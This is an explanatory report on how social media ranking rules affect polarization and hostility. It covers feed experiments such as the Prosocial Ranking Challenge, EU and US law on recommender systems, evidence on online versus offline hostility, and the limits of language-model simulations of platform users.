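| Approval across political divides | Both sides' reactions, or a model's guess at them | Use the lower of the two sides' scores | Bland posts win, and accurate posts that one side dislikes lose |
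| Fewer extreme posters | How often an account posts and how toxic its posts are | Lower political posts by accounts over a limit | Busy accounts also write many constructive posts |
| Constructive comments | Classifiers' scores for qualities such as reasoning and curiosity | Good qualities minus bad ones | A classifier may reward something else, such as length |

People won't rate every post they see, but a platform could ask them for their general priorities and apply those to unrated posts. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 young adults designed a news feed for an imaginary person. They put trustworthiness and diversity first but kept some posts because they were entertaining or relevant. They found the results more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. The study deliberately left out people whose behaviour already matched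 what they said they wanted, so it doesn't show how many users would welcome this approach.

The values approach does something similar with the 19 values from Schwartz's theory. Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 2 and achievement a weight of −1. A post about a neighbour's fundraiser, which scores 3 for caring and 0 for achievement, gets 6 points. A post about a promotion, which scores 1 for caring and 3 for achievement, gets −1.

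In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tested whether participants could tell such a feed from X's own without labels. They could, but it became harder, up to a point, as they adjusted more values. A person who moves a dozen sliders may therefore have little idea how they have changed their feed.

Community Notes uses the best-known bridging rule. A simple version for feeds scores each post by the lower of two groups' ratings. If Democrats would give a post 5 out of 5 and Republicans 2, it scores 2 and ranks below a post that gets 3 from one side and 4 from the other. This rule could fill a feed with uncontroversial posts, such as puppies and weather warnings. Stray and colleagues avoided this by applying their version only to posts about politics or social issues.

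Limiting extreme posters, as the Bluesky "diversified extremity" feed did, needs no judgement about what the two sides like.

To favour constructive conversation, Stray and colleagues used classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. One of their formulas was:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The bridging score is an average of qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The subtracted terms cover traits such as moral outrage, alienation and insults. A friendly comment that scores 0.6 for bridging and 0.2 and 0.1 on the subtracted terms gets 0.45 overall. A well-argued but nastier comment with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6 gets 0.25, although its bridging score is higher. The researchers had to drop a classifier for nuance because it mostly picked out long comments.

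### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

For the largest comparison of such rules, Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose ways to rank posts, and a panel of academics judged the proposals. The experiment compared three winning rules and two chosen by the organisers on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025.

A browser extension changed the feeds, much as in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. The researchers' server waited half a second before replying to everyone, including the control group, so that differences in loading speed couldn't affect the comparison. The table gives the effect of each rule on an index of affective polarization.

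| Rule | What it did | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | Reordered posts and comments by their bridging scores | No significant change |
| Raise constructive posts and lower toxic ones | Reordered them by the formula above | −0.042 SD |
| Challenge stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with politically surprising ones, such as a liberal taking a conservative position | No significant change |
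| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model thought would interest both parties | No significant change |
| Add news | Inserted stories on matching topics from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

On average, the five rules reduced polarization by 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 degrees on the feeling thermometers. People became a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own. Their trust in people in general also rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Each rule's estimated effect was to reduce polarization, but the experiment was too small to show which rule was best.

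Adding news did not improve participants' scores when they were asked which recent headlines were true. The news may have made the other party seem less alien without leaving people with facts they could recall. The quiz also had only five headlines in each survey, so it could easily have missed some learning.

#### Time and enjoyment

The effect on use differed by platform. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. For a rough sense of scale, participants in the 2022 hiding experiment spent about 14 minutes a day on Facebook in their desktop browsers and 24 on Twitter. Relative to those figures, time on Facebook would have fallen by less than 3% and time on X would have risen by just over 1%.

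The researchers don't know why people spent more time on X. Each person's ranking rule applied to all three sites at once, so some of that time could have moved from the other two. In both experiments, people spent less time on Facebook but not significantly less on Twitter, later X. A calmer feed may therefore reduce time spent on X less than time spent on Facebook.

The paper's subtitle promises less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", which overstates the result, since users spent less time on two of the three platforms. The diverse-approval rule was an exception on all three. It made no significant difference to time spent on Facebook or Reddit, but reduced it on X.

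People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD on an index that asked about useful information, meaningful connections and upsetting content. The rules that added news and challenged stereotypes accounted for most of this. They replaced some posts that people had wanted to see with posts from unfamiliar accounts, and the political news in late 2024 probably upset some people. The rule that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarization without significantly worsening people's experiences, so it looks like the most promising of the five.

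#### How much weight the result can bear

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and were included in the results, but only 3,739 answered the final survey. People in the six groups dropped out at similar rates, which makes a biased comparison less likely. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Some rules started only in October, so by the final survey in January the people assigned to them had used them for a little over three months instead of six.

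The researchers tested ten main outcomes and found significant changes in three. With that many tests, one or two could easily be due to chance, and the polarization result only narrowly passed the usual 5% threshold. But the researchers had registered the outcomes in advance, and the polarization result is similar to earlier ones. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of about two degrees, and an experiment that asked people to follow opposing news outlets on Facebook produced one of about one degree.

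The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* compares this with one-off exercises, such as a conversation or a quiz, which reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees before the effect wears off. It calls the effects of a ranking change permanent. The experiment didn't show this, because it didn't test what happens after the rule stops, but a platform could keep a rule running indefinitely.

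Members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project that would let people on Bluesky and related apps use such feeds. Unlike the extension, it would reach people on their phones. But most users would be people who had sought out a calmer feed, so researchers may learn more from the project about whether anyone wants one than about how it affects everyone else.

### Reordering news comments

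Jigsaw also tested its classifiers on comment sections. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*, showed 460 American news readers a mock-up phone screen with ten comments under each of two *New York Times* articles. One was an opinion piece about politics and the other a list of New York's best restaurants. Different groups saw comments in the newspaper's own order or those that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories.

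For the political article, constructive and curious comments both made the discussion seem more informative and trustworthy, by about half a standard deviation. Readers also found it more interesting and less hostile. They were no more likely to say they would come back, so a newspaper might get a better comment section without gaining visits.

Personal stories made no significant difference under the political article, where some readers saw them as biased. Readers of the restaurant list wanted recommendations, so constructive comments helped there, but curious ones didn't because they asked questions instead of recommending places. Ranking all of a platform's comments by one quality would therefore improve some discussions and do nothing for others.

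Many readers complained about long comments, especially in the constructive group. One called them "a little exhausting to read". Ranking long comments lower might help, though it would also push down some of the best arguments.

Google employees ran this study on Google's own classifiers, and the participants read each set of comments for only a minute or two. Nobody wrote a reply, so the study can't show whether putting polite comments at the top would lead people to reply politely.

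### Which feed leaves people with accurate beliefs?

An engaging feed can also mislead people who enjoy it. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested this in 2023 with an artificial feed. First, about 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts arguing for or against six statements. Three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

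About 1,000 other people then gave their views on each statement, read three posts about it and answered again. The researchers assigned each person one of five ways to choose the posts:

- at random
- by total votes, up or down
- by upvotes from people with the reader's own politics, which imitates personalized engagement-based ranking
- by how evenly upvotes were split between liberals and conservatives, a form of bridging
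- by upvotes from the other side plus "passes" from the reader's own side, which the researchers call intelligence-based ranking

The last rule shows readers arguments that their own side tends to overlook. For example, if conservatives like a post about the stock market and liberals are indifferent to it, the rule shows it to liberals.

The personalized engagement feed did worst overall. Its users rated the posts the most insightful and gave them the most upvotes, but ended up further apart and less accurate than users of the other feeds.

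The alternatives had mixed results. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition and compared them. On matters of opinion, a bridging group was closer to consensus than a personalized-engagement group 65% of the time, but closer than a random-feed group only 35% of the time. A possible reason is that the bridging rule ranked posts only by how evenly liberals and conservatives upvoted them. A post with 20 upvotes from each side would rank above one with 150 from liberals and 120 from conservatives.

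The average forecast was more accurate with intelligence-based ranking than with the random feed 67% of the time, and more accurate than with personalized engagement ranking 60% of the time. But intelligence-based ranking beat the plain list of posts with the most votes only 17% of the time, even though people found that list the least civil and the most emotional. Rude posts can evidently contain useful arguments, or at least do little harm to a forecast.

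Public accounts have simplified this. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* quotes Burton as saying that the intelligence-based rule beat engagement-based ranking, but in the 2024 results only the personalized version did. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) says more cautiously that no approach was best in every situation. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), the conference version published in April, also reports only partial support for the two alternatives.

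Three forecasts are too few to establish that any ranking rule makes people more accurate. Two of the three events didn't happen, so a feed that merely made people more doubtful would have scored well on both. The finding about personalized engagement is more useful because it shows that people can rate a feed highly even when it makes them less accurate, which platforms that rely on satisfaction surveys would miss.

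### What European law requires

Burton and colleagues think regulation may be needed, since platforms may refuse any rule that threatens their business. The European Union already regulates ranking through the Digital Services Act, though the Act has no rule about which posts should come first.

Article 27 requires all platforms except those run by small companies to explain how their ranking works. They must say why some parameters matter more than others and describe any options people have for changing them. Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

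This guarantees users a choice, but the alternative feed may not be calmer. A list of the country's most popular posts would need no profiling, and the Bluesky experiment suggests that ranking by popularity can spread more toxic political content than personalization does. People also have to select the option. Three-quarters of the X users in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had been using the ranked feed, although they could switch to the chronological one with a tap.

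Articles 34 and 35 could have more effect. Every year, the largest platforms must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections, public debate and people's mental wellbeing. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, which can include testing and changing their ranking. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

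#### The Commission's decisions

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the Act, for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising database and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. None of these breaches concerned how X ranked posts. In 2026 the Commission turned to the design of feeds.

| Date | Platform | Preliminary finding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll |
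| 10 July 2026 | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | A "rabbit hole effect" in the For You feed |

The European Commission argued in February that a constant supply of new videos can put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". Its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, so a maximum fine could be about $11 billion.

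MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists the features in the July finding against Meta. Meta has to change them or risk a fine that could reach billions of euros, according to NL Times' *“Addictive design”: Instagram & Facebook violating EU rules, says European Commission* (2026).

The November finding deals most directly with ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* attributes the rabbit-hole effect, in which a feed keeps showing users more of the same harmful material, to the recommender system itself. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the Commission told TikTok to change the feed.

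The Commission issued all three as preliminary findings, which a company can contest before any final decision or fine. They mainly concern compulsive use and harmful spirals rather than insults or political hostility. A platform might satisfy the Commission on infinite scroll by adding breaks, while still giving an angry reply ten times the weight of a like.

### Design and immunity in the United States

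The United States has no general law on feed ranking. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service may not be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts disagree about whether this protection covers a platform's decision to recommend that information.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia let the case continue because it considered the recommendation TikTok's own speech. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's ranking had helped radicalise the killer. Another federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred her claims, because arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them.

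Many plaintiffs now try to avoid the problem by suing over a product's design instead of its content. They can argue that infinite scroll or night-time notifications would harm a child whatever the posts contained. Meta's settlement of up to $18 billion with nearly all US states resolved such claims.

A settlement sets no precedent, so other platforms can't learn from it whether Section 230 would protect them. It also has little bearing on ranking that favours hostility, because a claim that a feed showed somebody too many angry posts depends on what the posts said. Such a claim is much closer to those that failed in *M.P. v. Meta*. Suits over scam advertisements face a similar difficulty.

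### The free-speech objection

Even without Section 230, a law regulating ranking would have to satisfy the First Amendment. Choosing what goes at the top of a feed resembles choosing what goes on a newspaper's front page, and a government that could order platforms to promote "constructive" posts could exclude its critics from that category. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts according to their own content standards.

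The objection applies even when no government is involved. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites research in which platforms mistook minority users' descriptions of racist abuse for hate speech. A ranking rule that relies on a toxicity classifier could push the same posts down the feed without users noticing. The paper also warns that governments or platforms could use its method to force values on people.

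Engagement-based ranking already promotes some speech over other speech, so leaving it alone isn't neutral. This is a better answer to the charge of censorship than the common reply that lowering a post doesn't censor it. That reply is true up to a point, but a post in 400th place has few readers, and its author may never find out why. The present system's lack of neutrality justifies scrutinizing it, but it doesn't follow that a government should choose the replacement.

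The Supreme Court majority in *Moody* also said it wasn't dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how people behave online. A platform that says its ranking only reflects what users want may therefore have a weaker claim to be an editor. But nearly every large platform also applies some standards of its own. X's feed, for example, combines predicted reactions with rules about spam, gore and insults.

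Laws are easier to defend when they leave the choice of posts to users, because officials don't have to decide which opinions are divisive. Examples are a right to switch off profiling and a right to use a feed built by somebody else. Limits on autoplay and notifications also avoid that judgment, since they apply whatever a post says. The European Act's duty to reduce risks to public debate is harder to defend because somebody has to judge which speech creates the risk.

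The experiments also give lawmakers a practical reason not to require a particular ranking formula. A rule that helped under a political article did little under a restaurant list, and hiding toxic posts may have made some people lonelier. A law could instead require the largest platforms to test alternatives on randomly chosen users and publish the effects on usage, hostility and wellbeing.

Such a duty could still be challenged in court in the United States. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A duty to publish an experiment's measured results might be easier to defend, since a company wouldn't have to take a position on what counts as hateful. It would also produce evidence that researchers can't collect with browser extensions, especially about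 what happens on phones.

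## Whether platforms worsen behaviour or expose it

People who agree that social media is full of hostility often disagree about where it comes from. On one view, platforms mostly expose what was already there. Some people have always insulted strangers or looked for extreme material, but few others used to see it. If that is right, a better ranking formula would hide the hostility without removing much of it.

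On the other view, platforms create more hostility. Ranking shows provocative posts to more people, likes and payments reward the people who write them, and readers who see insults every day start to reply with their own. *Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) cites a strong version of this argument, that anyone who logs on becomes susceptible to hostility. It adds that fast written exchanges between strangers may weaken empathy, which could make people ruder even without ranking.

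A platform can both expose a person's bad behaviour and worsen it. A man who has shouted at the television for thirty years may bring the same temper to X, where other people can see it. If he notices that his angriest posts do best, he may write more of them.

### Dividing up the hostile posts

An invented example shows how much each explanation could contribute to what someone sees. Suppose a person reads 100 posts in a chronological feed, and 5 are hostile. Ranking the feed raises the hostile share to 8% and keeps them reading for 120 posts, so they see 120 × 0.08 = 9.6 hostile posts.

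| Where the hostile posts come from | Number |
|---|---|
| Present without ranking | 5.0 |
| Ranking's selection, in the first 100 posts | 3.0 |
| Longer use (20 more posts at the ranked rate) | 1.6 |
| Total | 9.6 |

Ranking adds 4.6 hostile posts, nearly doubling the total to 9.6, but slightly more than half of that total would have appeared anyway. A critic and a defender of the platform could each accurately cite one of these facts. The 1.6 hostile posts among the 20 additional posts also depend partly on selection, because 20 more posts at the chronological rate would have included only one hostile post.

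These numbers don't show whether anybody has changed. Past rewards may already have raised the original 5, and all 4.6 extra posts could come from people who were just as hostile before they joined.

### Hostile people online and offline

Many people think the internet brings out the worst in those who are polite in person. Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, tested this idea in eight studies with 8,434 participants. In four of the surveys, people reported separately how often they were hostile in political discussions online and in person. One survey used the same eight items for both settings, including humiliating or bullying others for their political views.

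The table shows average hostility on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (several times a day), with the correlation between each person's two scores.

| Survey | Offline | Online | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Denmark | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| United States, second | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| United States, third | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

People who were never hostile face to face had predicted scores for self-reported online hostility between 0.003 and 0.028, which is close to never. This is evidence against the idea that the internet turns peaceful people hostile.

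Online discussions still felt nastier, and Bor and Petersen think visibility is part of the reason. On the same kind of scale, Danes scored 0.38 for seeing strangers attacked online and 0.17 for seeing it offline. Their scores for being attacked themselves were much closer, at 0.15 and 0.11. The Americans showed the same pattern with smaller differences. An insult under a popular post can reach thousands of people, far more than would hear it in a pub.

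The link between online and offline hostility also holds beyond these two countries. In 2023 Bor, Marie and colleagues surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries. People whose offline hostility was one standard deviation above average were about 0.77 standard deviations above average in online hostility, and the link was strong in every country. People who said they would take big risks for status were also more hostile. Affective polarization didn't predict hostility, so a feed that makes people warmer towards the other party may not make them less abusive.

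People reported hostility towards people like them more often in less democratic and more unequal countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the frequency ranged from 0.18 in Sweden to 0.46 in Turkey. Many of these countries use the same global platforms, so platform design can't be the whole explanation.

These surveys are good evidence against the idea that people who are polite offline become bullies online. They are much weaker evidence about whether platforms have made people more hostile in general. The correlation between online and offline hostility depends on how people compare with one another, so it would stay the same if ten years of social media had raised everybody's hostility equally in both settings. Bor and colleagues accept that some people may have become radicalised online and then grown hostile offline.

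The data are also self-reported. People who take pride in being blunt may give high answers to both sets of questions, which would inflate the correlation. People in the first American survey reported equal hostility online and face to face, even though they talked about politics less online, so a typical online discussion may have been more likely to turn hostile.

### Online arguments since Usenet

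If ranking were the main cause of hostility, people should have argued more politely before it existed. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) compared eight platforms over 34 years, starting with Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web.

Avalle and colleagues found similar patterns of toxicity regardless of the platform, topic or period. Longer conversations were more toxic, but conversations didn't necessarily become more toxic as they went on, and toxic comments didn't always drive people away. The researchers take this as a sign that much of the toxicity depends on human behaviour. People also quarrelled on Usenet, which had no engagement-based ranking, so quarrels can start without it.

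But the comparison covers what people wrote, and ranking mainly affects what they read. A pattern such as the link between length and toxicity can also persist while the amount of toxicity changes. Usenet's early users were an unusual group, and modern platforms delete some of the worst comments, so opposing changes could partly mask each other.

### How viewers reach extreme YouTube channels

The view that platforms expose existing behaviour also applies to what people choose to watch. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues combined surveys with the 2020 browsing records of 1,181 people. A small group accounted for most of the viewing of extremist channels and of "alternative" ones, which can serve as a gateway to them. These viewers had already scored high on resentment about race and gender, and they often subscribed to the channels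 or followed links from other websites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw or clicked on recommendations for such videos.

According to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tracked the web browsing of a large representative sample and found that people often reached YouTube videos through links on other sites. Tests with automated accounts suggest that recommendations become only slightly more extreme. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* uses an ideological scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). Accounts trained on very right-wing videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 as they followed the recommendations, and those trained on very left-wing videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79.

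Other researchers blame YouTube more. *Systematic review*, a review of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, found that six of seven studies implicated the recommender in leading viewers to extremist material. In one, a viewer could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks, although the browsing records suggest that few people without prior interest do so.

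The browsing records can't show where the interest came from, though. Someone might have found a channel through a recommendation in 2017, subscribed, and watched it ever since. A study of their browsing in 2020 would record a subscriber who chose the channel. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that something similar happens on X, where people who turned on the ranking followed more conservative activists.

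Chen and colleagues also suggest that recommendations to extreme channels may have been rare because YouTube had already changed its system. If so, the algorithm may have mattered more in earlier years. They caution that their findings "do not exonerate the platform", according to Dartmouth. A report from the ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, found that YouTube still frequently recommended alternative or extremist videos to people who were watching one. A resentful viewer who comes for one video may go on to watch others that YouTube recommends, so existing demand and recommendations can reinforce each other.

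### A divided network of simulated users

Nobody can restart Facebook without ranking to see how its users would have behaved, so Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a small platform with 500 users. They based each user's age, religion, party and interests on a respondent to a large American election survey, and used a language model, mostly GPT-4o-mini, to choose the users' actions. In each of 10,000 steps, one user could repost something from a feed of ten posts, write about a news story, or follow somebody.

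The users divided themselves by party. The researchers measured this with the E–I index:

E–I = (links between parties − links within parties) / all links between or within parties

The average was −0.84, which means only about 8% of these links crossed party lines. Attention was also very unequal, with 10% of users holding 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

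On Larooij and Törnberg's basic platform, half of each feed consisted of strangers' posts chosen for high engagement, so their statement that these divisions appeared without recommendation algorithms isn't quite accurate. Only the chronological version removed this ranking, by showing strangers' posts newest first. Its users remained just as divided by party, so the claim about division still holds. However, the researchers measured who followed whom, not how rudely users treated each other.

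They tested six remedies, including the chronological version.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Newest first | The most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203, but partisan users gained relatively more influence |
| Fewer heavily reposted posts | The most-followed user had 132 followers, with no measurable effect on party division |
| More posts from the other party | Little change |
| More empathetic and well-reasoned posts | Cross-party links rose from about 8% to 13%, but attention became slightly more unequal |
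| Hidden follower and repost counts | More following and reposting, but little change in division |
| Hidden profiles | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the cause is more basic than ranking. People find new accounts through reposts, so if they mostly repost what stirs their partisan feelings, their networks will grow along party lines.

#### Do the simulated users behave like people?

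Törnberg also co-wrote one of the most damaging criticisms of such simulations, *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026). The study used the same kind of platform but varied the descriptions that told the model whom to imitate. The full descriptions included each person's party, their 2020 vote, and lists of the people and groups they loved or hated. With these details, almost no links formed between the parties, even in a feed that promoted posts from the other side. Without these details, the simulated users still had political views, such as being "slightly liberal", but cross-party links approached 21.5%, the rate in a study of American legislators on Twitter.

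The simulated users were already hostile to the other party before the simulation began. In a questionnaire given beforehand, every Democrat with a full description called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican said the same of Democrats. The gap between their warmth towards the two parties was 15 points wider than among the real people they were based on.

Michailidis and colleagues suspect that the model treats every survey answer as an instruction. A real person may say they dislike a politician when asked, but then post about football. Telling the simulated users that they loved or hated football didn't make them less divided by politics. No version of the user descriptions matched all the real-world figures, so the researchers couldn't pick one as correct.

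The problem may lie partly in the language models. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (2024), Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues had six models choose friends for 50 invented people, with no social media platform involved. All six overestimated how much people choose friends who share their politics. Models can also make simulated people too agreeable. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that simulated discussions often drift towards consensus when real ones would remain in conflict.

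Larooij and Törnberg had also raised doubts about such simulations in a review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), which found that researchers often judged a simulation by whether it seemed believable.

Simulations have had some success. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), Li, Wertz and colleagues added news to the feeds of simulated users, who then engaged with more news. This resembled the result of an earlier experiment, in which real people paid more attention to news. But they recommend using simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, not to replace those tests. By that standard, the 2025 simulation gives researchers a good reason to study how reposting shapes networks, but is weak evidence that real platforms would be just as divided without ranking.

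### A small minority and a large audience

Only 3.1% of the accounts that commented on Reddit ever posted a toxic comment, according to *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022). These 929,000 accounts wrote a third of all comments, but only about 14 million of their 559 million comments, or 2.5%, were toxic. Across the whole site, 0.8% of comments were toxic.

More than half of Reddit accounts (55.2%) still took part in a thread that contained at least one toxic comment. This figure excludes people who only read Reddit.

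*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies, with 1,090 participants, in which people greatly overestimated the size of this minority. On average, they guessed that about 43% of Reddit users post severely toxic comments, according to Nautilus. That is roughly 14 times the 3.1% in the Reddit data. The studies covered only Americans, two platforms and two kinds of harmful behaviour, as PsyPost notes. The ratio also depends on how strictly a classifier defines toxicity, but no reasonable definition seems likely to close the gap.

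Toxic posting is sometimes spread across many users. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that a significant fraction of Twitter users in its sample posted at least some toxic content, although most had low average toxicity scores. On Naver, even the least active commenters were often uncivil. Perhaps a few people write most of the worst abuse, and many ordinary people are occasionally rude.

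Hostile users can also be unusually visible. Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, analysed 9.25 million posts from 2019 to 2021 by people who had answered surveys. Users who were more hostile posted more often and had more followers. They also tended to know more about politics and take more interest in it.

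#### How real posts can give a false picture

Suppose 100 people use a platform. Ninety-seven of them write one civil post a day, and the other three each write ten hostile ones. Of the day's 127 posts, 30 are hostile, or 24%. If the ranking makes each hostile post 1.5 times as likely to appear as a civil one, hostile posts make up 32% of the feed.

Every post in this feed is genuine, but a reader who treats the feed as a sample of the town will conclude that about a third of their neighbours are hostile, when the true figure is 3%. Even the chronological feed would mislead them, because people who post more appear in it more often. A platform can therefore expose real behaviour and still give its users a false idea of what people are like.

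Such mistakes can affect how people see society and how they behave. Lee and colleagues note that seeing harmful behaviour online can make Americans more cynical about society. In the Bluesky experiment, people with the engagement-based feed came to see partisans as more hostile towards each other. Some people may then decide that insults are normal and join in, while others stay quiet, which would make the feed even less representative.

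Large numbers can mislead when critics use them to describe platforms. Facebook reported in 2017 that posts by Russian trolls had reached up to 126 million Americans. According to the University of Pennsylvania, those posts made up about 0.004%, or one in 25,000, of the posts Americans saw in their news feeds. Readers need both figures to judge the problem, since even rare posts can do harm.

### What would show that people had changed

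To find out whether a platform changes people, researchers have to compare each person with their own past behaviour. Suppose one user scores 2 for hostility every month and another scores 8. That difference may have existed before either joined. If the first user's score later rises to 4, their behaviour has changed, even though they are still much less hostile than the second user.

In *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, Rasmussen and Petersen (2023) studied Twitter during the 2020 American election year and found that events outside the platform drove every major shift in hostility. These events drew in people who hadn't been disposed to hostility before, so a fixed group of hostile people can't account for all of the hostility. Users in the most hostile and one-sided networks magnified the effect of the events. The study didn't compare ranking rules, so it can't show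 how much ranking contributed.

The 2022 experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues comes closer, because people's own posts became less toxic while a browser extension hid toxic content from them. This is good evidence that what people see affects how they write. But their posts may have become less toxic only because they had fewer insults to answer. If their tempers had improved, they should also have been politer on sites where the extension hid nothing, and stayed politer for a while after it stopped hiding content.

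The Bluesky experiment found no detectable change in what people posted, but it couldn't rule out a fairly large one and didn't test the effect of likes.

A better experiment would randomly give new users of a platform either a ranked or a chronological feed for a year. Researchers would record their posts and survey them about their behaviour offline, then switch everyone to the same feed. If the ranked-feed group kept writing more hostile posts after the switch, the ranking would have had a lasting effect on them. If the difference disappeared within days, the ranked feed had probably just given them more to argue with. The researchers should also count how many people in each group posted an insult for the first time, because a higher total number of hostile posts could come entirely from a few users who were already hostile when they joined.
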